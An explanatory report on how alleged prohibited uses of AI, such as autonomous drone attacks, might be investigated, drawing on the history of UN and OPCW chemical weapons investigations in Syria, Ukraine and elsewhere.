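# Investigating Alleged Prohibited Uses of AI: Lessons from Chemical Weapons Investigations

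## What does it mean to investigate a banned use of AI?

An investigation of prohibited AI use examines whether someone used artificial intelligence in a way that a law or treaty forbids. States have almost no experience with such investigations, but they have investigated alleged chemical attacks for decades. Some of the AI rules that governments are now discussing would similarly need a body that can take up an accusation, collect evidence and reach a finding that other states will trust.

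An invented case shows what such a body would face. A drone strikes a convoy and kills eleven people. The victims' government accuses its enemy of using an autonomous weapon, meaning one that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. The accused government admits the strike but says the drone was remotely operated, and that a human operator picked out the convoy and gave the command to attack. Both states belong to a treaty that forbids autonomous attacks on people but permits remotely operated ones.

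An investigator has three questions to answer:

- Did the event happen? Did a drone hit this convoy, at this place and time, and kill these people?
- Did the attacker use AI in the forbidden way? Here that means asking whether software or a person chose the target.
- Who is responsible? Investigators call this attribution: identifying who carried out an act, as distinct from establishing that it happened.

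Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. In the convoy case, both governments agree that the strike happened and whose drone it was, and dispute only how the drone came to attack. If both armies flew the same model and neither admitted the attack, investigators might find good evidence that software chose the target and still not know whose software it was. An accused government can also deny that any strike took place.

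If doctors find traces of the nerve agent sarin in a victim's blood, they have evidence that something happened and strong evidence that it was a forbidden chemical attack, though someone still has to rule out an accident or a staged release. In the convoy case, the physical damage doesn't show whether AI was used in a forbidden way, because the crater and the wounds look the same whether a person or a program picked the target.

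It also matters who the dead were. If they were civilians and the attacker meant to hit them, the strike was a war crime whatever the weapon, and an investigator could establish that without examining the software. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable for an unlawful attack because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But if the eleven were soldiers, the strike may have been lawful in every other respect, and the accusation depends entirely on how the drone selected them.

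Real wars are already close to this case. NPR reported in November 2026 that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, with humans still in control, though very remotely. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used "killer robots" in Ukraine and Gaza, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and no international body is responsible for determining which one fits a particular strike.

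### Bans on use and bans on capability

A use ban forbids certain uses of a technology, whereas a capability ban forbids developing, producing or stockpiling it. Under a capability ban, inspectors can visit a depot in peacetime and compare its contents with what the state has declared, and a single forbidden item is a breach. Under a use ban, a state can lawfully keep the same item in the same depot for years, so inspectors have no breach to find until someone uses it in a forbidden way.

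Suppose inspectors had examined the convoy drone the day before the strike. They might have found a camera, a radio link, an explosive charge and a computer with software that recognises vehicles. An operator could use that software to keep the camera on a truck he had already chosen. With a different setting, the software could choose the truck. From a thorough inspection, the inspectors would have learned that the drone could do both, but nothing about which its owners would use it for the next day.

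A capability ban would avoid this problem, but such a ban is hard to write for AI. Autonomous weapons are made mostly from ordinary parts, and people can copy software at no cost. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. Armies also want autonomy for tasks that few people propose to ban, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Most proposals therefore target particular uses, which often can't be checked until after they have happened.

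Investigations often begin after a banned use of AI has ended, but not always. Some forbidden uses go on for months or years, and a regulator can catch them in progress. An employer who runs emotion-recognition software on his staff, for example, does so every working day. A state would break a ban on giving AI control of nuclear launch on the day it handed over the decision, possibly long before any launch. An investigation after the launch would come too late to be of much use, so a useful check would have to take place in peacetime, inside one of the state's most secret systems.

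### Which uses governments and campaigners want to ban

The broadest list of candidates comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, according to the campaign's press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent figures, ask governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers offer examples but endorse no particular wording. They also separate red lines on AI uses (what people may do with a system) from those on AI behaviours (what a system may be able to do), which roughly matches the distinction between use bans and capability bans.

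The longest list of AI use bans already in force is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, eight of them in effect since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 5 prohibits practices that involve AI systems and leaves the technology itself legal. Article 5 generally also forbids selling a system for the banned purpose or putting it into service, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. Only the rule on live facial recognition and similar identification by police covers use alone.

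The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

The campaign's list includes autonomous attacks on people, and would prohibit the deployment and use of weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. The UN and the ICRC also want bans and restrictions, and renewed their joint appeal in August 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Article 5 of the AI Act does not cover such attacks when the systems serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act exempts those systems.

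The campaign would forbid states from delegating nuclear launch authority or other critical nuclear command decisions to AI. The leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of these decisions. Their agreement is a political understanding, with no text that a third state could accuse either of them of violating.

Bans on mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse because of the score) have the widest formal support. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against both. The EU has a binding ban on social scoring, but it bans only certain methods of surveillance. These include indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions,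 live biometric identification by police in public places.

The examples SpaceDaily reported when the campaign began included AI-run cyberattacks. The campaign's own list places these under behaviours and refers to the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could break such a rule before any attack took place. An investigator would then examine what the developer released and with what safeguards, rather than who broke into a power company and whether AI carried out the attack. Article 5 does not ban cyberattacks.

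Deceptive impersonation is on both lists in different forms. The campaign would prohibit any system that leads users to believe they are dealing with a human without disclosing that it is an AI. Article 5 treats impersonation as one kind of harmful manipulation, for which the Bundesnetzagentur lists four required conditions: someone must have sold, put into service or used an AI system; the system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; the aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour; and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. A chatbot that harmlessly passes for a person would break the campaign's rule but not Article 5, though other parts of the AI Act require disclosure. An investigator would find a breach of the campaign's rule much easier to prove.

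One of the remaining EU bans is closer to the convoy case than any of these. Article 5 forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts about criminal activity. Using the same program to make the same prediction about the same person can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the officer contributed. An investigator has to reconstruct the human's part in the decision, which is what the two governments dispute about the drone.

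Inside the EU, market surveillance authorities can do this reconstruction. They are the regulators that member states appoint, and they enforce Article 5, as the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). These authorities deal with companies and public agencies under their own jurisdiction, which a court can order to hand over documents, but nobody has comparable power over two states at war.

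### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The nearest thing to a global ban on an AI use is under discussion in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum of 128 states that decides by consensus. Its Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Support for controls was broad, and three weeks earlier 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable (*'Killer robots'*, a Reuters report in The News International, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were also reluctant.

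The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The instrument may be binding or optional. The conference's Swiss chair called the decision a significant achievement, but the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night of talks. Løvold favours a treaty, and the account reflects that, but the order of events is still informative. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Most of the criticism has been about the loss of "negotiate". For anyone who might one day investigate a breach, the loss of "prohibitions"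 seems more serious, because without prohibitions an investigator has nothing to test an accusation against. The experts have a draft definition and draft prohibitions to work from, but states have adopted neither, and any single party can block them.

No global treaty yet bans a use of AI, so there is no breach to investigate. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that join it, but it sets general duties on human rights and democracy and does not list forbidden uses. The convoy case will stay hypothetical under treaty law until at least 2028, and perhaps for much longer. That leaves some time to work out how an investigation would run, and states may be more willing to accept a prohibition if they can see how someone would check compliance.

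### Why compare with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, offers more lessons than other arms treaties. It forbids use as well as development, production and stockpiling, and its permanent technical body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has its own inspectors. The OPCW and the UN have also investigated alleged attacks during a war, in Syria, where the accused government and its allies disputed the findings. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW for part of that war, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but that agency's inspectors mainly account for nuclear material in peacetime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. An AI ban that covered only use would be harder to investigate than the CWC in one respect. Because the CWC also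 bans possession, a hidden stock of sarin is a violation even if it is never used, and inspectors who find one have a case against its owner whatever they can prove about a particular attack. Under a ban on use alone, possessing a hangar full of drones able to choose their own targets would not be a violation.

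## How is an alleged chemical attack investigated?

There are two international systems for investigating an alleged chemical attack. The first grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. In this respect, the Protocol resembles the AI bans now under discussion more closely than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does. The Protocol did not provide for inspectors, so in 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of possible use and establish the facts. This authority is called the Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the second system and has taken over most of the work on chemical weapons since 1997.

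### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

Under General Assembly resolution 42/37 C, any UN member state can bring an allegation to the Secretary-General, whether or not it was the victim. It must offer credible information that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General alone then decides whether to send a team. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, count this independence as a major strength because the permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto an investigation, but they note that the Secretary-General cannot force a government to let the team in.

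The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) looks after the mechanism. According to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, the Security Council backed the mechanism in August 1988 with resolution 620. The Council encouraged prompt investigations and undertook to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again, but did not promise to adopt any.

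The mechanism has no inspectors of its own. Member states nominate people and laboratories to a roster, which in November 2024 held 638 experts who could join a mission, 129 consultants who could advise on one, and 92 laboratories. UNODA keeps their names and nationalities confidential. Guidelines from 1989 cover every step from the request to the final report. In 2022, experts rehearsed a full investigation in Berlin.

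A team may also say who was responsible if its instructions allow it. Jakob and colleagues think the general mandate permits attribution, but whether a particular mission attempts it depends on the request, the circumstances and the politics at the time.

Results have depended heavily on access. Between 1984 and 1988, while the mechanism was still taking shape, Iran let UN experts in to examine its claims against Iraq, and they confirmed several times that someone had used chemical weapons. Both superpowers opposed those investigations at first, the Soviet Union because it thought they intruded on the Security Council's powers and the United States because it wanted Iraq to win the war. In 1992 Mozambique's government accused the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, but the UN team could not establish whether one had happened.

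In the other 1992 case, by contrast, Armenia requested an investigation to clear its name after Azerbaijan accused it of using chemical weapons. The team found no evidence of chemical weapons use. The accused government in the convoy case could also request an investigation, provided it had something to show the investigators.

### Yellow rain

The UN's first such inquiry, before the permanent mechanism existed, went badly. In the early 1980s the United States accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of attacking the Hmong, a people in Laos, with chemicals and toxins. It made similar accusations about Vietnamese troops in Cambodia and Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Hmong refugees said aircraft had released a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and that people then became sick and died. American officials said a laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce, in samples from the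 region.

The General Assembly asked for an impartial investigation in 1980, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. None of the accused governments would cooperate, so the experts never reached a site. They relied on refugees' accounts and on samples that others had collected. In 1982 they reported findings that pointed to "the possible use of some sort of toxic chemical substance in some instances", but they could not determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons.

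A group around the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson examined the yellow spots and found that they consisted largely of pollen. The grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. Wild honeybees in Southeast Asia leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, and their droppings fall in yellow showers. Meselson and his colleagues were caught in one in Thailand in 1984. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain tested more samples and could not confirm the toxins. Jakob and colleagues cite independent experts who concluded that the incidents probably had a natural cause, but the United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

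Bee droppings explain the yellow spots, but they don't rule out gas attacks on Hmong villages. No investigator arrived in time to collect reliable samples, so nobody is likely to settle that question now. The UN experts lacked samples with a documented history and comparison samples from places where no attack had happened. If they had collected spotted leaves from such places, they might have discovered the role of bees themselves.

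Investigators of AI use will also encounter innocent explanations of this kind. A drone that swerves into the wrong truck because its operator lost the video link can look much like one that selected the truck on its own.

### Ghouta, August 2013

The UNSGM was not used for two decades after 1992. In March 2013 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, activated it for Syria, where the government had accused rebels of a chemical attack and Western states were making allegations against the government. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the team, which included experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Negotiating access took months, and the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets hit Ghouta, an area of opposition-held suburbs a short drive away.

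The inspectors were already in the city, but they took five days to reach the scene. The Syrian government had to agree, opposition groups had to guarantee safe passage, and both sides had to stop shooting for a few hours each day. On 26 August snipers fired on the lead car of the convoy. The team replaced the car and went on to the suburb of Moadamiyah. They visited Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August.

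The inspectors interviewed more than 50 survivors, medical staff and first responders. Local doctors had gathered a group of survivors, and the inspectors chose which of them to examine and took blood, urine and hair samples. Sarin binds to an enzyme that the nerves need and stays attached to it in the blood for weeks, so a laboratory can detect exposure after the gas has gone. The inspectors also collected 30 environmental samples, such as soil and dust. Sarin decays quickly in the open, but one of its breakdown products has almost no other source, so finding that product in a sample points to sarin.

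The inspectors photographed and measured what remained of the rockets. One type was about 330 millimetres across, and they estimated that its warhead could hold about 56 litres of liquid. If a rocket had not been moved since it landed, they could work out the direction it had come from.

They reported on 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack. They found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin had struck the three suburbs. Ban told the Security Council that 85% of the blood samples had tested positive.

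The team acknowledged that many people had walked through the sites before it arrived, and that someone might have moved or tampered with rocket fragments. This weakens the evidence from the fragments more than the overall finding, which also relied on blood tests. To fake those results, someone would have had to expose dozens of patients to sarin.

Sellström's team was instructed to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. It named no attacker, but it published the flight directions of two rockets. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, drew these on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Syrian army base. Weapons analysts later estimated that the larger rocket could not have flown nearly that far. The flight direction was sound evidence, but it could not establish where along the line the rocket had been launched.

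By Jakob and colleagues' count, the mission examined seven alleged attacks in Syria and confirmed chemical weapons use in four, including Ghouta. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the CWC that October, and the OPCW took over responsibility for new allegations.

### The procedure that no state has used

The CWC sets out a procedure for investigating alleged use in Part XI of its Verification Annex. A member state sends the Director-General of the OPCW a request that states where and when the attack happened, what chemical it suspects and what the effects were. The Director-General informs the other members and sends inspectors as soon as safety allows. The inspectors may enter any area that the attack could have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps, and they may take samples and interview witnesses. They must submit a preliminary report to the Director-General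 within 72 hours of their return and a final report within 30 days. If the laboratory finds impurities that could help identify where the chemical came from, the inspectors must report them.

On paper, this procedure is fast and powerful. It also covers tear gas and other riot control agents, which the CWC lets police use but forbids as a method of warfare. But a state has to request it. Ahmet Üzümcü, the former Director-General, explained in *The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (May 2024) that the Director-General has no authority to start either this procedure or a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of any site in a member state), and that no state had activated the mechanism since the CWC took effect in 1997.

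In April 2014, reports of chlorine attacks in Syria began to multiply. Üzümcü felt that the OPCW could not ignore them, but he could not start a Part XI investigation himself. Instead, on 29 April he announced the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), a team that determines whether toxic chemicals were used as weapons in Syria, without naming who used them. The OPCW bases the FFM on the Director-General's general authority to uphold the "object and purpose" of the CWC. It also cites decisions of its Executive Council (the smaller body of member states that oversees compliance), a 2013 Security Council resolution, and Syria's acceptance.

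Syria's acceptance probably mattered most. The government agreed the FFM's terms of reference with the OPCW, which conceded little because the team would not assign blame. No other state had to file a formal accusation.

In March 2026 Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, took a narrower view of his powers. Speaking about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, he told members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this". The two views are compatible only if the FFM rested on Syria's consent and the backing of the two councils, with the Director-General's general authority adding little. Üzümcü's improvisation also worked in a country that had just joined the CWC under heavy pressure, so a body that investigates AI use should not count on an energetic director to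 make up for missing powers.

### From a trench to the laboratory

The OPCW's first report on Ukraine shows in unusual detail how its experts handle physical evidence. On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and then something hit the ground. One of them found a silver canister in the trench. He smelled something pungent, his eyes and mouth began to water, and he left. The samples then passed through several hands, as the OPCW (2024) recounts:

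1. Ukrainian investigators arrived almost two days later. They filmed themselves collecting the canister, soil from a dark splatter beside it, and comparison soil from about ten metres away. They sealed each item and recorded who held it.
2. An OPCW team travelled to Ukraine, checked that the seals were intact, and put each item inside a second sealed package.
3. The OPCW's own laboratory opened the packages with Ukrainian observers present. It mixed each soil sample until it was uniform and divided it into equal portions. It extracted the canister's contents with two solvents and divided the extracts too.
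4. Two outside laboratories each received a set and analysed it without contact with the other.

Both laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in the canister and in the soil from the splatter. One of them also found a very small amount in the comparison soil, but this doesn't cast much doubt on the finding, since the gas could have drifted along the trench.

The chain of custody is the documented handling of evidence from collection to analysis. Anyone who doubts the result can use it to check who had the sample on a given day and whether its seal was intact. Splitting the samples between two laboratories guards against an error or a dishonest analyst in one of them, because the two sets of results would then probably disagree.

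The outside laboratories belong to a network of designated laboratories, which the OPCW approves after testing how well they identify unknown chemicals. The Director-General chooses which laboratories to use in each case, and the OPCW does not tell its members which ones. It also includes control samples, whose contents it already knows, among the real ones to check the laboratories' work.

This last precaution came up in a public dispute in 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had detected BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that this was the real poison. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample and was unrelated to the case, according to al-bab's *To Blame or Not to Blame?*. Lavrov had been reading from a confidential laboratory report.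 The day before he spoke, Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wifi from a nearby car park.

In Ukraine, the OPCW team gave digital files nearly as much attention as soil samples. It examined the metadata of photographs and videos (data on when, where and with what equipment they were recorded) and compared them with the written records. It filmed messages on witnesses' phones and checked their times against the chain of command's account of who had reported what. It interviewed witnesses with only an interpreter present, so that no Ukrainian official could listen in.

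The OPCW states that such metadata identify time, place and equipment "with certainty", which is too strong because people can edit metadata. The comparison with phone messages, witness accounts and paperwork is stronger evidence, since a forger would have to make them all consistent.

A chain of custody also begins only when someone collects the evidence. By then the canister had been in the trench for almost two days, and the only witnesses to how it got there were soldiers from one side. Careful records can show that nobody swapped the canister on its way to the laboratory, but not that a Russian drone dropped it.

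### When the team cannot reach the site

The OPCW prefers to collect its own evidence, but in Syria it often could not. In May 2014, both sides promised its Fact-Finding Mission safe passage to the village of Kafr Zita, but the team turned back after its convoy was attacked. It kept gathering evidence from other sources about Kafr Zita and two other villages. That September, it reported "compelling" evidence that a toxic chemical had been used "systematically and repeatedly", and concluded with a high degree of confidence that the chemical was chlorine.

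Casualties who cross a border can be easier to reach than the place where they fell ill. After the attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, the FFM did not visit the site before it reported. Its members attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and watched medical staff take samples from survivors. People who had been to the town provided soil and other objects, and later the Syrian government did too. The team could confirm the source of the blood samples because it had seen them taken, but it had to rely on other people's accounts of where the soil came from.

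It therefore stated plainly that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin and that some of them had died, but said only that the sarin had "likely" come from a crater in a road.

The FFM's experts usually interview casualties, witnesses, first responders and the doctors who treated the casualties. They also review admission records, clinical histories and autopsy findings, and examine munitions when it is safe to do so. They asked the Assad government for evidence too, but that government was often the accused party. Its successors have been more cooperative. Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the new authorities had given OPCW investigators access to Syrian territory and to original documents. He said the FFM had visited a site near Aleppo in December 2025 and had requested logs, reports and flight records from Syrian military locations. Investigators of an alleged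 AI attack would want similar records, and would usually have to ask the accused government for them.

### A finding that the evidence is not enough

By February 2024 the FFM had reported on 74 alleged attacks. It concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of them: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three.

One of the other 54 came from the Syrian government, which reported that the Islamic State group had used toxic chemicals against another armed group in Al-Yarmouk, a district of Damascus, on 22 October 2017. The government said several fighters had struggled to breathe and lost consciousness. The FFM visited the area, took photographs and videos, interviewed witnesses and exchanged documents with the government. The OPCW (2024) published the result more than six years after the alleged attack.

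The laboratories had found no scheduled chemicals (those the CWC lists for special control), none of their precursors or breakdown products, no riot control agents, and no compounds that would point to chlorine. The team tried to find more people who had been in the area at the time, but several had died in the war or gone missing, and others agreed to talk and then changed their minds. The team concluded that the information was not sufficient to provide reasonable grounds to determine that anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon.

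"Reasonable grounds" is a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before an investigator states a conclusion. The evidence for this allegation did not meet it, but the men in Al-Yarmouk may still have breathed something harmful. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so its absence from samples doesn't rule it out. The finding is some evidence against critics' claim that the FFM was biased against the Syrian government, because a team determined to find chemical attacks everywhere would probably not have reached it. That evidence is limited, because the government made this allegation and a team biased against the government might also have rejected it.

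### Sudan and Ukraine

Neither the UNSGM nor Part XI appears to have been used since 2013, although two wars have produced many allegations. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* lists Syria in March 2013 as the latest activation of the UNSGM. Üzümcü said in May 2024 that no state had ever used Part XI, and there is no sign that one has done so since.

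Witnesses and journalists have accused Sudan's army of using chlorine in 2024 and 2025, which the government denies. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and published a report in September 2026. Two witnesses, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft, barrel-like objects and strange fumes at an oil refinery north of Khartoum, after which around 20 workers had trouble breathing. The team judged the accounts credible and consistent but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Medical records from the refinery's clinic might help, if anyone has kept them.

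Sudan's government said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in July (*Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). In November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical assistance, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet (*禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026). Some member states have asked Sudan for explanations, as the CWC allows. Arias had said in March that the OPCW had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" to do more. Two years after the alleged attack on the refinery, the accused government and the investigators both say they are willing, but the former officials are still calling for an investigation to begin.

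Ukraine used Article VIII of the CWC, a more modest route than Part XI. Under Article VIII, a member state can ask the OPCW for technical assistance without any other state's agreement, as Britain did after the Skripal poisoning and Germany did in 2020 after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The requesting state supplies the evidence, or invites the experts to collect it, and the OPCW tests it.

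After the Illinka report, the OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in grenades and soil from further incidents, using nine samples. It did so for a third time in June 2025, using seven samples (OPCW, 2025). In all three cases, it was satisfied that the chain of custody was intact. CS is a riot control agent, and such agents are banned in warfare, so finding it on a battlefield is serious in itself. But the OPCW stressed that its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin of the toxic chemical", SpaceWar reported.

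Russia has used the same article. In July 2025 it asked for a technical assistance visit to support its own allegations against Ukraine, and the two sides were still discussing legal and technical questions that November. Fenin (2026) reports in *Следствие везли* that Russia now expects the experts in 2027.

Ukraine itself then attributed the Illinka incident to Russian forces. In November 2026, it sent OPCW members a national report prepared with the organisation's help. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the use of CS in Ukraine to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports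 that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication from a defunct channel. Russia was disputing the link between the grenade and its forces, which the matching results from two laboratories could not establish.

Officials from 34 countries and the EU responded that the OPCW should now identify the perpetrators, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026). Britain had already argued, in the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, that existing mandates allowed this. Arias disagreed in March 2026. He said his staff could lend expertise to a state investigating an attack on its own territory, but that the member states had to decide, case by case, whether to set up an independent system for naming perpetrators. So far they have decided to do so only for Syria.

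## How did investigators in Syria decide who was responsible?

Two bodies have named the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The UN Security Council created the first, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), in August 2015 with resolution 2235. It stopped work in November 2017, after Russian vetoes blocked its renewal. The OPCW's members then voted to have the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019.

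Both bodies could investigate an attack only after the FFM had found that someone had used or probably used a toxic chemical as a weapon. They also received the FFM's evidence.

The JIM's task was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, groups or governments who had carried out, organised or sponsored an attack, or were otherwise involved. According to the UN fact sheet *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018), a panel of three led a staff of 23. They could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and they could not protect witnesses.

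### How sure the investigators had to be

The panel found no precedent for an investigation of this kind, so it wrote its own rules. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016) set out three grades of evidence:

- Overwhelming evidence is "highly convincing".
- Substantial evidence is "very solid".
- Sufficient evidence is credible and reliable enough for the panel to find that a party was involved.

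If the evidence did not meet the lowest grade, the panel would tell the Security Council. The grades have no numbers attached, and the definition of the lowest is nearly circular, because evidence is sufficient when the panel thinks it supports a finding.

The IIT uses a single standard, "reasonable grounds", as the FFM did at Al-Yarmouk. This standard, which UN commissions of inquiry commonly use, requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. It is lower than the "clear and convincing evidence" that Sellström's team reported for Ghouta, and much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The IIT cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the CWC. It reports to the OPCW's member states and the UN Secretary-General, and gives its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

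Between them, the two bodies have made these attributions:

| Date | Place | Chemical | Party named | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Syrian government | JIM |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Syrian government | JIM |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Syrian government | JIM |
| August 2015 | Marea | Mustard agent | Islamic State | JIM |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Mustard agent | Islamic State | IIT |
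| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Mustard agent | Islamic State | JIM |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zita | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT |
| 24 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian government | IIT |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Sheikhoun | Sarin | Syrian government | JIM |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT |
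| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT |

The JIM did not name someone every time. It took up nine cases in its first year and attributed four.

Umm Hawsh was one of the simpler cases. Mortar shells containing mustard agent hit the village, and weapons experts put their range at one to two kilometres. Only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, who held the village, were that close. The shells had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State had its positions. Because the short range left so few possible culprits, the panel didn't need to know who made the shells or which individuals fired them.

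### Khan Sheikhoun

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin killed around 100 people in Khan Sheikhoun, a town held by armed opposition groups. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) sets out the evidence in enough detail for readers to check its reasoning.

The JIM never visited the town because it decided that it would learn too little from a visit to justify the danger. The crater from which the sarin came had been disturbed, and was later filled with concrete. The Nusra Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled the area. The JIM instead worked from the FFM's files, satellite images, photographs and videos, and interviewed 17 more witnesses. It also visited Shayrat, the Syrian airbase from which France and the United States said the attacking aircraft had taken off.

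The investigators began with eight possible explanations, including some that governments had put forward. They examined three in depth: that an aircraft had dropped a chemical bomb, that someone had set off a container of sarin on the ground to incriminate the government, and that an ordinary air strike had hit a store of chemicals.

The third explanation soon failed. One supposed store was a building where rescuers had treated victims that morning. The other was a house damaged by an explosion, but the Syrian government's own samples from it contained no trace of sarin.

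The JIM asked three institutes and two experts to study pictures of the crater and assess whether a bomb or a device on the ground had made it. The crater was about a metre and a half across and half a metre deep, in a paved road. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant marks, so there could not have been a large explosion. A piece of metal was buried deep in the hole, which suggested that something heavy had hit the road at high speed. The experts thought the most likely cause was a liquid-filled bomb with only a small explosive charge.

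The Syrian government proposed instead that someone had placed up to 10 kilograms of explosive on the road beside 25 litres of sarin. The experts replied that such a blast would have done much more damage to the surroundings. One institute said it could not exclude other causes, and the JIM accepted that it could not completely rule out a device on the ground. Yet in its list of findings, the panel stated without qualification that an aerial bomb made the crater, a firmer conclusion than the analysis supports.

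The crater also contained a filler cap, which closes the hole through which a bomb is filled. According to information the JIM received, the cap matched Syrian chemical bombs and no others. With a chain of custody, it would have been very strong evidence, but unidentified people had removed the remnants, so the panel gave them less weight.

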